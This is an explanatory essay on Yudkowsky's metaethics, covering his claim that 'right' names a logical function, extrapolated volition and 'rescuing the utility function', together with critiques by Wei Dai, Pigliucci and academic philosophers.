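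Suppose someone rewires Yudkowsky's brain so that he feels the same joy at proofs whose words contain a lot of vowels. He says that this wouldn't make those proofs elegant. His feeling would now be about vowels, and different facts would make it accurate. He also claims that the feeling itself would change and become "vowelly".

He then applies this to morality. The American philosopher William Frankena listed many things that people value for their own sake, including life, health, happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky says that the feeling of rightness is about things like these, not about logical functions, which nobody had heard of when the feeling evolved. If someone reprogrammed a person to count paperclips, that person would feel that he was doing what leads to paperclips, not that he had formed a new opinion about what is right.

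The essay drew 941 comments, according to GreaterWrong (2012), an alternative site for reading LessWrong, and some of the first were about this claim. One reader asked how Yudkowsky knew. He replied that a person whose motives were changed, with as little else changed as possible, could compare the new motive with his memories of the old one and find that they didn't match. The new motive would also feel simpler, because there is less to wonder about in counting paperclips than in being just.

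Another reader described Bob, who settles many moral questions by asking whether something disgusts him. Maggots, corpses and men kissing all disgust Bob, and brain scans show much the same activity each time. After therapy, he is no longer disgusted by men kissing. He would probably remember his old disgust as ordinary disgust, even though what disgusts him has changed. The reader added that hypnotists can make people feel disgust at harmless things, and that he had seen no reports of this disgust feeling different. Someone else replied that small changes might leave a feeling intact but large ones would not. For example, a sense of taste triggered only by bright lights would probably feel rather strange.

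Nobody in this exchange had much evidence. As one commenter said, how a feeling changes depends on how brains happen to work, so the claim doesn't belong in an argument about whether morality is logical. Yudkowsky doesn't need the claim, because he can hold that the old feeling was about life and happiness and the new one is about paperclips, even if the two feel identical. But if they could feel identical, a person could not tell from the feeling alone which function his word "right" refers to.

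The vowel case is also easier than most real cases, because all the relevant wiring changes at once. It is unclear whether Bob, before the therapy, was making a mistake about right and wrong or correctly applying a function that included his disgust. Yudkowsky concedes that a mathematician with different training would have somewhat different standards of elegance, but he treats these standards as much closer to each other than to anger. Such differences do little harm with proofs, but two similar moral functions could disagree about whom to save.

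### Is it really better to save lives than to make paperclips?

In the last part of *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky imagines a reader who raises a series of doubts about the paperclip maximizer, which he calls Clippy. The reader asks whether it is really better to do what is right than to make paperclips. Yudkowsky answers that it is, because "better" stands for some way of ranking outcomes, and anybody who worked out that ranking would find that it puts life and consciousness above paperclips.

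The reader then asks whether people are justified in keeping their own sense of what is better. Yudkowsky again says yes, because "justified" also refers to a logical function, and keeping that sense satisfies the function. Clippy wouldn't be persuaded, but when it decides whether to change itself, it looks for what Yudkowsky calls "clippyflurphs" rather than justifications.

Yudkowsky agrees that it is arbitrary for Clippy to make paperclips, since a choice is arbitrary when nothing justifies it, and nothing justifies filling the universe with paperclips. Clippy could point out that nothing clippyflurphs saving lives, but that is a different complaint. Yudkowsky thinks it no more shows that saving lives is arbitrary than that the number 17 is a right triangle.

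Yudkowsky says the same about any further doubt. If the reader still worries that it is "really" no better to do what is right, then "really" must mean something too. Working out what it means will give the reader another ranking, which must be a logical one because nobody will find it by searching the physical universe. Yudkowsky therefore says that moral judgement is "logic all the way down". He adds that logical facts affect the world only where something computes them. Human brains roughly compute what is right, but Clippy, natural selection and pocket calculators don't.

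This looks circular, because each answer relies on the standard that the reader is questioning. Yudkowsky had just dismissed Xannon's definition as circular, so he needs to explain how his own case differs. It does differ as an account of meaning, because Xannon's rule mentions only opinions about fairness and is empty unless somebody supplies another idea of fairness, while Yudkowsky's function already ranks outcomes by whether people live, whether they are happy and so on.

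The circle is a very weak defence of human values, though. Clippy could hold the same conversation with itself and answer yes just as firmly every time. Some standards do fail the test. For example, a rule to accept only beliefs that a neutral judge has certified fails because no neutral judge has certified the rule itself. But many standards would pass, including some dreadful ones.

Yudkowsky would again reply that nobody can argue from a neutral position, and that even people who defend logic have to use it. But agents face pressure to reason alike that they don't face to value alike. An agent that reasons badly about poison will soon drink some and die, whereas Clippy, which makes no mistakes about poison or anything else, may do very well with its different values.

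The reader could also ask a better question by defining "really better" so that one outcome is really better than another only if every agent that reasons without error would prefer it. This definition is clear in Yudkowsky's terms. But by this standard saving lives isn't really better than making paperclips, because Clippy reasons without error and prefers the paperclips. Yudkowsky says only that whatever ranking the reader has in mind will "probably" favour life, and this one does not. He can answer that the reader is no longer using "better" in its usual sense, but the reader may reply that he was worried about this other sense all along.

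### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, published *Morality Isn’t Logical* on 26 December 2012. He says that morality isn't logical in the way mathematics is, and that in this respect it is more like literary criticism. In a system of logic, people can check whether an argument is a proof, and if the system is consistent, a correct proof guarantees that nobody will ever prove the opposite. Moral arguments give no such guarantee, because someone can always make another moral argument that reverses the conclusion.

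In the comments, he gave two essays as examples of what he meant. In *Circular Altruism*, Yudkowsky had argued that people should multiply their concern for one person by the number of people affected. Wei Dai's *Shut Up and Divide?* had reversed the argument. Someone might be willing to pay $10 to save one stranger and $100 to save a million. If he multiplies the first figure, he should pay $10 million to save the million. If he divides the second, each stranger is worth a hundredth of a cent to him. Both arguments remove the same inconsistency, and logic doesn't determine which figure he should give up.

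Wei Dai concludes that someone who thinks hard about fairness may just be moving at random from one conclusion to the next, depending on his mood and which arguments he meets first. Wei Dai is unsure what Yudkowsky means by calling morality logic. If Yudkowsky means only that moral thinking follows some algorithm that people could study, the same is true of literary criticism. Wei Dai worries that the word "logic" will lead readers to assume that moral reasoning is as reliable as mathematics.

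The user RobbBB divided Yudkowsky's view into three claims. The first is that precise versions of words like "fair" are reasonable improvements on what people now mean by them. The second is that these precise versions don't commit anyone to anything stranger than ordinary physics and mathematics. The third is that it is useful to keep using moral language in this improved form. Yudkowsky liked the division. Wei Dai said that if he granted the first claim, he couldn't think of an objection to the other two, so for him the dispute was about whether anyone can make moral words precise.

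Yudkowsky then explained that a statement is "logical", in his sense, if it uses axioms to narrow down a range of possible mathematical structures, as opposed to picking out a part of the physical world. The idea of careful reasoning comes from a separate requirement, which he called "effectiveness". People can apply an effective description without consulting their own reactions. A description of fear isn't effective if people can use it only by imagining being frightened and seeing what happens.

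Yudkowsky conceded that he had not given an effective description of morality, and that his own moral arguments mostly appeal to reasons he hopes other people share rather than to axioms. He claimed that these reasons do have an effective description, as would any idealised version of them, although nobody has written one down.

Wei Dai objected that the claim was too weak to distinguish morality from anything else if Yudkowsky meant only that an algorithm could describe moral thinking, and that nobody knew enough to support the stronger claim that people's reasons form a consistent set of unknown axioms. Wei Dai also asked how moral arguments, implicit reasons and a final set of values were supposed to fit together, and which procedure turned the arguments and reasons into the final values.

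Other people defended Yudkowsky's general approach. RobbBB compared modern moralists to the Pythagoreans, who reasoned carelessly about numbers and split into factions over whether irrational numbers exist. Later mathematicians still managed to make the subject precise. Another commenter said that if someone writes a number on a note and puts it in a box, the box contains a number even if nobody can ever find out which one. In the same way, people might know what kind of thing morality is without knowing what it requires.

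These replies show that muddled reasoning about a subject doesn't prove that the subject is muddled. Wei Dai could accept this, because he claimed only that nobody yet knows how to reason carefully about morality and that doing so may turn out to be impossible. He also pointed out that a search for the right precise version is easier when people expect a simple answer, and Yudkowsky thinks human values are complicated.

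His point about the order of arguments is a stronger objection than his point about proof. The comparison with the box assumes that exactly one number is inside. In 2008 Yudkowsky had said that a person's function includes the arguments that would change his mind. If someone would multiply after hearing the arguments in one order but divide after hearing them in another, then "what he would conclude after hearing all the arguments" doesn't pick out a single function. Yudkowsky had already conceded to Toby Ord that moral development need not end in a single system of values, but the comparison with arithmetic makes this easy to forget.

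### Pigliucci on both

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, thought Yudkowsky was largely right and Wei Dai was not. Pigliucci regarded some of LessWrong's favourite ideas about the future of AI as borderline pseudoscience, but he thought Yudkowsky was exactly right about the pie, and for the right reasons. He also agreed that there is no stone tablet, and that no change to the physical universe would make it right to slaughter babies.

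Pigliucci objected to the claim that morality is logic "all the way down". He said that logic needs axioms, and that Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. He argued that the biology of conscious social animals justifies this assumption, while logic and physics do not. He was following Aristotle, who held that morality makes sense only for beings with certain needs and goals. On this view, the axioms come from human nature, including the effects of culture on it, and people use logic to reason from them.

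He criticized Wei Dai more sharply, accusing him of confusing logic with deductive proof. Inductive and probabilistic reasoning are also part of logic, and logicians can assess such reasoning without proving its conclusions. People disagree about morality, but they also disagree about evolution and vaccines, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about them. On a scale from literary criticism to mathematics, Pigliucci placed ethics closer to mathematics.

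The first of these points is fair, since an argument can be good without being a proof. The second is weaker, because scientists agree on methods for finding out whether a vaccine causes autism, and people who reject the answer are mostly ignoring those methods. Wei Dai was asking whether ethics has any comparable method, and the vaccine example doesn't show that it does.

Several readers told Pigliucci that he and Yudkowsky disagreed less than he thought. Ian Pollock suggested that for Yudkowsky, biology explains why humans care about morality rather than paperclips. A reader called Paul said that evolution and culture caused him to value life but were not his reasons for valuing it. If they were, he would have to approve of anything that left him with more descendants. Paul thought Yudkowsky's phrase was about what justifies moral judgements, not where they came from.

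Pigliucci replied that the phrase was trivial in this case. He argued that a psychopath makes no logical error, so logic alone can't show that he is doing wrong without facts about human biology and culture. But Yudkowsky never said that psychopaths or paperclip maximizers contradict themselves, and he had said in the same essay that people need something like axioms to talk about fairness. In his view, the axioms of morality specify what the word "right" is about, so it makes no sense to ask biology to justify them. His slogan does obscure how human brains help give the word that meaning.

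The one real disagreement left between Pigliucci and Yudkowsky is whether morality is contingent. Pigliucci told another reader that numbers have an essence and morality doesn't, because morality is a contingent concept that applies to contingent beings. This is hard to reconcile with his agreement that no physical change could make it right to slaughter babies, since human nature is itself physical and could have been different. One of his readers imagined humans who lay eggs and leave their young to fend for themselves, and suggested that child neglect would not exist among them. Another answered that he could visit that world without changing his morality, because he would apply the same standard there to different facts. Yudkowsky would agree, and if the hatchlings suffered and their parents felt nothing, he would say that the parents were indifferent to something bad. Pigliucci would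 have to say either that the suffering was no longer bad or that something other than the parents' nature made it bad.

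## What does the later wiki entry say that "right" means?

In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky said that "right" refers to a logical function and listed some of the things this function favours. He didn't explain how to get from a person's present opinions, some of which are mistaken, to that function. He explains this in *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, one of his Arbital wiki entries from the mid-2010s.

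He argues there that when people ask what is right, they are asking, insofar as the question is meaningful, what a certain logical function returns for possible states of the world. This function is "analytically identical" to the result of extrapolating their current way of making decisions. Extrapolating it means working out how they would decide under better conditions, such as with more information or more time to think. "Analytically" means that the two are identical because of what "right" means, just as bachelors are unmarried because of what "bachelor" means.

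The definition has two steps, which are easier to keep apart in symbols. Let m be the speaker's mind at the moment of speaking. Extrapolation, E, takes m and returns a standard, f. The standard then takes a description of the world, w, and returns a verdict:

f = E(m)

verdict on w = f(w)

"Right" refers to f. Yudkowsky later calls it a "logical constant" that stays the same for one person at one moment. The trillionth decimal digit of pi is also a constant in this sense, because it has only one value, whatever anyone guesses. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so people have to remain uncertain about what is right.

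### Lemonade, revenge and green shoes

Yudkowsky's first example is someone who asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade and brings that, because he guesses she would want it if she knew what was in there. He has imagined her mind with one more fact in it. This is an easy case because the new fact affects only which drink she asks for, not what she cares about.

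His other examples go further. He names three directions in which to extrapolate a mind:

- **Knowledge.** The person has more true beliefs about the facts and about what her actions would lead to, as with the lemonade.
- **Arguments.** She can consider more arguments and judge whether they are valid. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations.
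- **Self-understanding.** Someone campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does it out of the goodness of his heart. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Yudkowsky includes some extra self-control here too.

Yudkowsky doesn't just write down a list of good things, because whoever writes such a list may later want to change it. If the ancient Greeks had had to tell an extremely powerful AI what to aim for, they might have chosen personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle, and their descendants would have been stuck with that choice. Someone who now tells an AI to promote liberal democratic values runs the same risk, because after more discussion he would probably want to adjust his definition of them. Telling the AI to do "what is right" doesn't help either, unless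 somebody can say what it should compute. But the Greeks could have noticed that people sometimes change their minds, and asked for whatever they would want after learning and thinking more.

The hard part is saying which changes of mind count. Yudkowsky admits that a rotating spiral might change a person's opinions by hacking the brain, and the theory must not treat that as an argument. He also admits that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control the others. If he used his own moral judgement to answer, he would be defining "right" partly in terms of what is right. His solution is to include in the function the conditions that each person would endorse for telling valid arguments from things that merely change their mind.

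This avoids the circle, but it makes the result depend heavily on where the person starts. A cult member might think an argument is valid only if his leader approves of it, and extrapolating him by that test could leave his views almost unchanged. On reflection, he might also come to endorse a better test. Yudkowsky gives no rule for choosing between the cult member's current test and the one he would later endorse.

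### What the theory has to preserve

Yudkowsky wants his theory to fit what people take for granted about morality before they have any theory of it. He lists these intuitions:

- A person can think that something is right and be wrong about it.
- Something can be wrong even if nobody knows it. An uneven division of a pie might be unfair although none of the people sharing it has noticed.
- People can learn more about what is right and improve their opinions.
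- A pill that changes what someone thinks is right doesn't change what is right.
- The things on William Frankena's list, such as life, happiness and knowledge, all seem reasonably good.
- People may be confused about what belongs on that list, but they aren't so confused that the whole answer could be "as many paperclips as possible".
- The correct method of finding out what is right can't be to pick whichever method would result in the most paperclips.

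He includes the point about methods because otherwise somebody could admit to not knowing what is right and then settle the question by a method that favours paperclips.

A simple theory that seems to fit the whole list is that good things have an extra property of rightness, which doesn't consist of anything more basic. Yudkowsky compares it to an XML tag, a label that programmers attach to a piece of data. Happiness would have such a tag, unlike paperclips. People would perceive the tags imperfectly, so they would make mistakes and correct some by looking harder. The tags would exist even when nobody was looking, and no pill could move them.

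Yudkowsky rejects the theory for five reasons:

- There are no such tags.
- If there were, it isn't obvious why anyone should care about them.
- Moving the tags around shouldn't be able to make it good to murder children.
- Human brains would have no way of perceiving them.
- Nobody can explain how humans could have evolved to care about them.

Of these, only the point about moving the tags concerns a conflict between the theory and people's moral intuitions. Many philosophers who agree with G. E. Moore that goodness is a property of its own kind would say that this point doesn't apply to them, because they accept that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. On their view, nobody could move the tag and leave the murder as it was. But they have to explain why a separate property can never differ unless the others do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia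 of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), critics have made this a leading argument against such views. Gideon Rosen and Kit Fine avoid it by denying that the connection holds in every possible world. Yudkowsky's objection does apply to them, because on their view the same murder could have had a different tag in some possible world.

### Six apples and a beach

Yudkowsky instead compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. There can be six apples without any of them carrying a tag with a 6 on it. People can miscount them and then correct themselves. There are still six when nobody is looking, and a pill that makes someone see seven doesn't add an apple. Scientists can explain how people see apples and how their brains count. If human history had gone differently, people's brains might have computed something other than a count, but there would still have been six apples.

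The comparison also applies to the intuition about paperclips. Someone who often miscounts, knows no axioms of arithmetic and feels confused about what numbers are could still be sure that the number of apples isn't a paperclip. Yudkowsky concludes that rightness could be the output of a similar but far more complicated function. The function starts from everything people now value and takes account of the arguments that would change their minds.

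He can also explain why people would care about this function but have no reason to care about tags. They already care about the child on the railway track, and the function describes what that concern and their other concerns would become after more thought. A tag on the rescue would be another thing in the world, unconnected to the child.

The entry adds a point that wasn't in the 2012 essay, which is that facts about a mind can be evidence about something the mind doesn't control. Yudkowsky gives the example of a superintelligence that tells someone how many grains of sand they would think were on a beach if they knew everything it knew and could think very fast. They have then learnt how many grains there are, though their brain had no effect on the number. Similarly, if a trustworthy AI told them that they wouldn't want to eat cows after long thought, they would have learnt something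 about whether eating cows is right.

However, the number of grains is defined without reference to anyone's brain. Anyone could check the improved brain's answer by counting, and if the two results differed, the brain would be wrong. The improved brain thinks there are a billion grains because there are a billion. But Yudkowsky defines "right" by what the extrapolated mind would conclude, so nobody could discover that its conclusion was mistaken. This brings back the *Euthyphro* question of whether the extrapolated person wants to save the child because it is right, or it is right because he would want it.

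Yudkowsky could reply that extrapolation only identifies the standard, and that by that standard the rescue is right because the child will live. The extrapolated person would give the same reason. This is a good explanation of why the rescue is right, but it doesn't explain what would make the standard itself correct.

### Where the theory fits in philosophy

Yudkowsky describes his theory in the standard terms of academic metaethics. He calls it cognitivist, which it plainly is.

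Yudkowsky calls his view naturalist because it doesn't rely on irreducible or non-natural properties. Philosophers usually apply a stricter test, which is whether people can discover a fact by broadly scientific methods, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there is little agreement on the details. Scientists can find out whether an act killed someone, and in principle they could study the brain to learn what a person's function is. But on Yudkowsky's view, it is a matter of logic that the function rates killing badly. So he is a naturalist about particular cases, but it is less clear that he is one about moral principles.

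*Reductionism in Ethics* (Heathwood 2013) defines reductionism as the view that moral facts are identical to facts of another kind. Yudkowsky's theory meets this definition because it identifies moral facts with facts about a function and the world. But he calls the theory reductionist because someone could potentially compute the answer, which the definition doesn't require. Someone who thinks goodness is pleasure is a reductionist even if nobody can measure pleasure.

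He also says that his theory is more synthetic than analytic. A synthetic truth is one that people can't learn just by understanding the words, such as that water is H2O. Yudkowsky's reasons are that people don't know their own minds well enough to run the extrapolation and don't have the computing power. The first is a good reason to call the extrapolation's results synthetic, but the second is a poor one. People can't multiply two 1,000-digit numbers in their heads either, and nobody calls the product an empirical discovery.

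His central claim is that "right" means the result of extrapolation. Because this is a claim about meaning, it makes him an analytic naturalist by the usual definition. He had said much the same in 2011, naming "analytical descriptivism" as one of the academic labels closest to his view. The two descriptions are compatible if one applies to his account of the word and the other to what a person would learn by using it, but he doesn't draw this distinction.

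(The remaining label, "externalist", depends on what he means by internalism.)

### The antecedents he names

Yudkowsky names three groups of earlier theories as the closest to his own. One is the reflective equilibrium of Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Goodman argued in the 1950s that people justify rules of inference and particular inferences by adjusting them to fit each other. They amend a rule if it supports an inference they can't accept, and they reject an inference if it breaks a rule they aren't willing to amend. Rawls later applied this method to justice. Yudkowsky's extrapolation also starts from a person's current judgements and revises them in light of each other. But Rawls described a method that people could use, whereas Yudkowsky says "right" refers to the end result of a process that no human could complete.

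He also names the ideal advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton. Harsanyi, an economist, wrote in 1977 that a person's true preferences are those he would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. These three conditions are very close to Yudkowsky's three directions. Harsanyi wanted to add up people's true preferences to find what was best for society, but he excluded malicious ones such as sadism and envy. Yudkowsky excludes nothing in advance, so if a sadist's cruelty survived extrapolation, it would be part of what "right" referred to when the sadist used it.

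Railton's example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels terrible but doesn't know that dehydration is the cause. A fully informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie. This is nearly the same as the lemonade case. But Railton is defining only what is good for one person, so he adds a step to reach morality. He says an act is morally right if it meets a standard that takes everyone's interests equally into account. Yudkowsky's theory has no such step, so other people's interests affect what someone's word "right" refers to only if that person would care about them after extrapolation. In Toby Ord's example, Mary values only her own pleasure until certain arguments persuade her otherwise. Whether her "right" takes other people into account could therefore depend on whether her extrapolation includes those arguments.

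Some criticisms philosophers have made of theories of this kind also apply to Yudkowsky's. Lonnie-Plus knows only a little more than Lonnie, but a person who knew everything would be very different from anyone alive. The knowledge might make him suicidal or mad, and Don Loeb doubted that his advice would be relevant to anyone's actual welfare. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that full information might be impossible, because someone who knows everything can't also know what it is like to experience things in ignorance. Yudkowsky has a partial answer to Loeb, because hardly anyone would endorse going mad as a way of finding out what is right. But he would then have to say how much knowledge to add.

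The last theory he names is Frank Jackson's moral functionalism, which *Moral Functionalism* (Jackson and Pettit 2023) explains. According to this theory, moral words get their meanings from their places in folk morality, the network of moral beliefs that ordinary people share. Some of these beliefs connect ordinary facts with moral ones (killing is typically wrong). Others connect moral claims with each other (it is always permissible to do what is best). The rest connect moral beliefs with behaviour (people who think they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians).

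To define "right", one writes all these beliefs out as a single long sentence, T, and replaces each moral word with a variable. If x_i is the variable that replaced "rightness", then

y is right if and only if ∃x_1 … ∃x_n [ y has x_i and T(x_1, …, x_n) ]

In words, an act is right if it has whichever property fills the place of rightness in the network. The right-hand side of the definition contains no moral words. Folk morality contains some contradictions and prejudices, so Jackson uses a "mature" version, which people would reach by removing the contradictions and arguing through their disagreements.

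Jackson and Yudkowsky agree that "right" already refers to something that people could specify only after a great deal of reflection, but they differ over whose reflection it is. Jackson starts from beliefs that a community shares. He and Pettit think it important that people who argue about abortion mean the same thing by their words, and they admit that some moral disagreements will turn out to be merely verbal if people never converge on one mature morality. Yudkowsky starts from one person's mind at one moment, so in his view people mean the same thing by "right" only if they are alike.

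Stephen Yablo raised a problem for Jackson that also applies to Yudkowsky. If "mature" just means whatever people end up believing, it could include something terrible. But if it means what they would believe after good reflection, Jackson's definition contains a value word, "good". Yudkowsky's answer, as with the spirals, would be to let people's own standards decide what counts as good reflection.

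### Must a valid moral argument persuade everyone?

There is one common intuition that Yudkowsky gives up. Many people feel that a valid moral argument should be able to persuade anyone who isn't making a mistake, and that if it can't, it must rest on somebody's private interests. He calls this moral internalism. The paperclip maximizer, Clippy, is the obvious counterexample, since it makes no error and no moral argument moves it. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who has this intuition can do one of three things:

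- He can give it up, and accept that Clippy's indifference is no evidence about what is right.
- He can keep it, and conclude that there are no valid moral arguments, because none of them would move Clippy.
- He can insist that all reasonable minds must agree that paperclips are pointless, although Clippy has perfectly accurate beliefs and makes excellent plans.

Yudkowsky gives up the intuition. He offers a strong reason, which is that someone who keeps it by rejecting every moral argument loses all his other intuitions about rightness. He also says, mistakenly, that rejecting every moral argument defeats itself because it wouldn't change Clippy's behaviour either. The intuition is about moral arguments, and "There are no valid moral arguments" isn't one, so it could be true even if Clippy ignored it.

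Some philosophers, including Richard Joyce, hold a position like this. Joyce argues that moral talk commits people to reasons that apply to everyone, whatever they want. If there are only natural facts, and these don't give everyone such reasons, then there are no moral facts. Yudkowsky could answer with an example from Jackson and Pettit. People once thought that being impossible to split was part of the meaning of "atom". When physicists split atoms, people dropped that part of the meaning and kept believing in atoms. Yudkowsky thinks that people should drop universal persuasion from the meaning of "right" in the same way. He calls his general rule for such cases "rescuing the utility function". Joyce would reply that this part of the meaning of "right" is too important to drop.

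Yudkowsky calls the claim that all reasonable minds must agree a word game. He also thinks it is dangerous, because it might lead AI developers to assume that a highly intelligent machine will behave well by default. Some moral realists hold that moral facts would move any fully rational person, and they would say his idea of reason is too narrow. They could agree with him that nobody can point to a place in Clippy's code where it drops a persuasive argument, and still say that an agent with no concern for other people's lives reasons badly about what to do. He is right about the practical danger, though, since calling Clippy irrational wouldn't stop it from killing anyone.

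Academic philosophers usually mean something else by "internalism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the main version as the view that nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to do something without being at least somewhat motivated to do it. Suppose Jones protests outside an abortion clinic until a friend convinces her that abortion is permissible. People would expect her to stop protesting. Internalists say she would stop because motivation is part of making a moral judgement. Externalists say the judgement would move her only because she also has a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right. Neither side claims that the friend's argument would convince everybody.

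Clippy doesn't settle the dispute between internalists and externalists. It could work out exactly what the human function returns and still not care. Externalists often use the example of an "amoralist", who seems to make moral judgements but feels no motivation to act on them. Internalists usually reply that such a person is only reporting what other people call right, not making moral judgements. Yudkowsky comes close to agreeing with the internalists about Clippy, because he says that it doesn't disagree with humans about what is right but is following a different plan. He could consistently hold that any mind that uses the moral function to make its decisions will have some motivation to obey it.

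His argument does bear on a stronger claim that J. L. Mackie made in 1977. Mackie thought that anything objectively good would make everyone who recognised it pursue it. He found nothing with this power, so he concluded that all claims about objective values are false. Yudkowsky agrees that nothing has this power, but he denies that morality requires it, as do most contemporary philosophers, including realists. When he calls his theory externalist, he means only that moral facts don't control every powerful agent, so he could take either side in the dispute about Jones.

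### Two more replies to Moore

In 2008, Yudkowsky replied to Moore's open question argument by saying that the question would no longer be open if people could write out their own moral function in full.

He modified this in *By Which It May Be Judged*. He says that even if he could write out the whole function in a form that people could compute, they would still feel like asking whether what it recommends is really right, despite having all the information they needed to answer. This is because they can't read their own source code, so the written description wouldn't match the form in which their brains represent rightness.

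Yudkowsky's reply to Moore is a claim about why a true identity might not feel true, and it doesn't depend on ranking one thing above another. Pigliucci took the later passage about Clippy to be the reply, and objected that it just assumes that life is better than paperclips.

In the wiki entry, Yudkowsky answers a slightly different question, whether extrapolated volition is good. He says that extrapolated volition and goodness aren't supposed to be obviously identical, because people don't start out with a theory of what "right" means. Their brains produce feelings of rightness and sometimes revise them, and it takes a lot of thought to see that a logical function is the best candidate for what those feelings are about.

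Philosophers similarly reply that if every truth about meaning were obvious, nobody could learn anything from a good definition, so people may well be able to understand a correct definition of "good" and still doubt it. Frankena, who wrote the list of valuable things that Yudkowsky borrows, objected in 1939 that people who accept a definition won't find the question open, so Moore was assuming what he needed to prove. Jackson replies that the question is open because nobody has finished working out the mature folk morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers still think Moore's argument refutes definitions of this kind, but that it has no force against naturalists who treat the identity as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O.

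The 2012 reply and the wiki reply are compatible. Someone could be convinced by argument that "right" refers to a certain function and still feel a doubt whenever he saw it written out. But the wiki reply makes a more useful claim, that thinking can close the question, whereas in 2012 Yudkowsky explained only why the feeling would remain.

Neither reply gives a reason to believe that the identity is true. Someone who thought that "right" means "what God commands" could also say that their identity isn't obvious and takes a long time to see. Yudkowsky's case for the identity has to come from the intuitions about error, learning and paperclips, and from his claim that a logical function fits them better than anything else.

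### Has he preserved moral realism?

In 2012 Yudkowsky claimed only that his view wasn't anti-realist. In the wiki entry he says he has rescued moral realism, which he describes as the view that there is a fact of the matter about how right something is. Jackson and Pettit's definition is fairly similar. For them, a realist thinks that moral words stand for properties and that some things have those properties. Yudkowsky's theory meets this definition as long as extrapolation gives a definite result.

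The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets a harder test by defining realism as the view that moral principles are stance-independent, meaning they don't depend on any agent's beliefs or attitudes. Once the function is fixed, Yudkowsky's theory passes this test too, since nobody's approval affects what the function returns. But f is E(m), and m is a mind with attitudes, so it is unclear whether the moral principle depends on those attitudes or whether they only determine which principle the speaker is talking about.

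Yudkowsky would say that a speaker's attitudes only determine what the speaker is talking about. Every word, including "six", gets its meaning from the people who use it, but this doesn't make the number of apples in a pile depend on anyone's attitudes. He also says that if people's minds had been different, the same things would still have been right in his sense of the word.

This may not be enough. Suppose a wine critic defines "fine" as "what my palate, as it is today, would prefer after I had tasted everything". The same wines will still be fine if an illness ruins his palate tomorrow, and he can be wrong about which wines are fine. Most people would still say he had defined fineness by his own taste. Yudkowsky's definition has the same structure. He says that the link between what people should do and their actual state of mind is part of the meaning of "should". The word "six" has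 no such link, because someone can fully explain its meaning without mentioning the mind of the person counting.

A reader who commented on the Arbital entry had the opposite worry, that Yudkowsky was making values too objective. The reader thought that rightness and goodness mean nothing apart from somebody's goals, just as no direction is better than another without a destination. Yudkowsky's theory does include a destination, which comes from the speaker's own mind, so the two views are closer than the comment suggests. Railton's description of what is good for a person as "objective, though relational" also fits Yudkowsky's account of what is right. People can discover what is right and be mistaken about it, but it always depends on whose values are extrapolated.

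## If rightness is not a basic part of the world, why keep the concept?

Yudkowsky denies that anything has a basic property of rightness, and he denies that a moral argument could move every mind. Someone who had expected both to be true might ask why he still uses the word "right". He answers in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, a sub-entry of the entry on extrapolated volition.

Yudkowsky starts from a rule in science called saving the phenomena, under which a new theory must still account for what people have already observed. Astronomers who put the Sun at the centre, for example, still had to explain why it appears to rise. He proposes a similar rule for values. When people discover that something they value consists of something else, they should by default go on valuing it. He points out that the rule contains the word "should", so it is advice about how to respond to such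 discoveries, not a description of how people do respond.

An AI could face the same problem. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that if designers state an AI's goal in terms of one model of the world and the AI then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined.

### People who value warmth

Yudkowsky imagines that humans value warmth for its own sake. They want the world outside them to be warm, not merely to feel warm, just as people want their friends to be happy and wouldn't settle for falsely believing it. Scientists then suggest that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the energy of particles moving at random. Somebody pictures tiny objects jiggling, gets no feeling of warmth from the picture, and rejects the theory, which the scientists later prove.

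She could react with horror and conclude that there are only particles, none of which has a temperature, and that a hot bath just tricks her nerves. Or she could decide that the bathwater is still hot and that she has learnt what its heat consists of. Since the thought of jiggling particles doesn't bring warmth to mind, she would then make a habit of imagining warmth whenever she imagines them. Yudkowsky recommends this, and he denies that it is self-deception or a consolation prize.

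His main argument is that people who say "there is really no such thing as heat" are claiming both that heat isn't one of the world's basic ingredients and that only basic ingredients are worth caring about. The scientists proved only the first claim, which is about physics. Yudkowsky thinks the second, which is about values, is a strange demand, because nobody had any reason to expect physics to match the picture of the world that humans are born with. Human emotions respond to that picture, so it is no surprise that they don't respond to particles.

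This is convincing about heat, partly because people can see how particles could do everything that heat does. Fast particles bump into slow ones and pass on some of their speed, which is how heat flows, and they shake apart the bonds that hold ice together. Yudkowsky chose the example for this reason. He concedes that it is much harder to see how a mind could consist of parts that aren't mental, but he thinks the same advice applies. He is asking for more in that case, because the woman with the bath has a proof that heat is kinetic energy, whereas someone worried about free will would have to trust that a similar explanation exists.

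Yudkowsky's entry contains no formulas, but a short one makes the rule easier to examine. Let U(x) be how much someone values x, a state of the world described in her old terms. Let τ(w) be the old description that best fits w, the state of the world according to physics. Her rescued values are then

V(w) = U(τ(w))

If w is a tub of fast-moving water molecules, τ(w) is "a hot bath", and V assigns it the value she always gave hot baths.

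There may be no single best translation τ. Yudkowsky imagines people who had treated the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable thing. After learning that the two have little in common physically, they could value both or change how they feel about one. U may also have gaps. Wei Dai argues in *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* that people's values seem to be only partly defined even for the world as they ordinarily picture it. Sometimes they can only answer "I don't know", and translating the question into physics won't give them a better answer.

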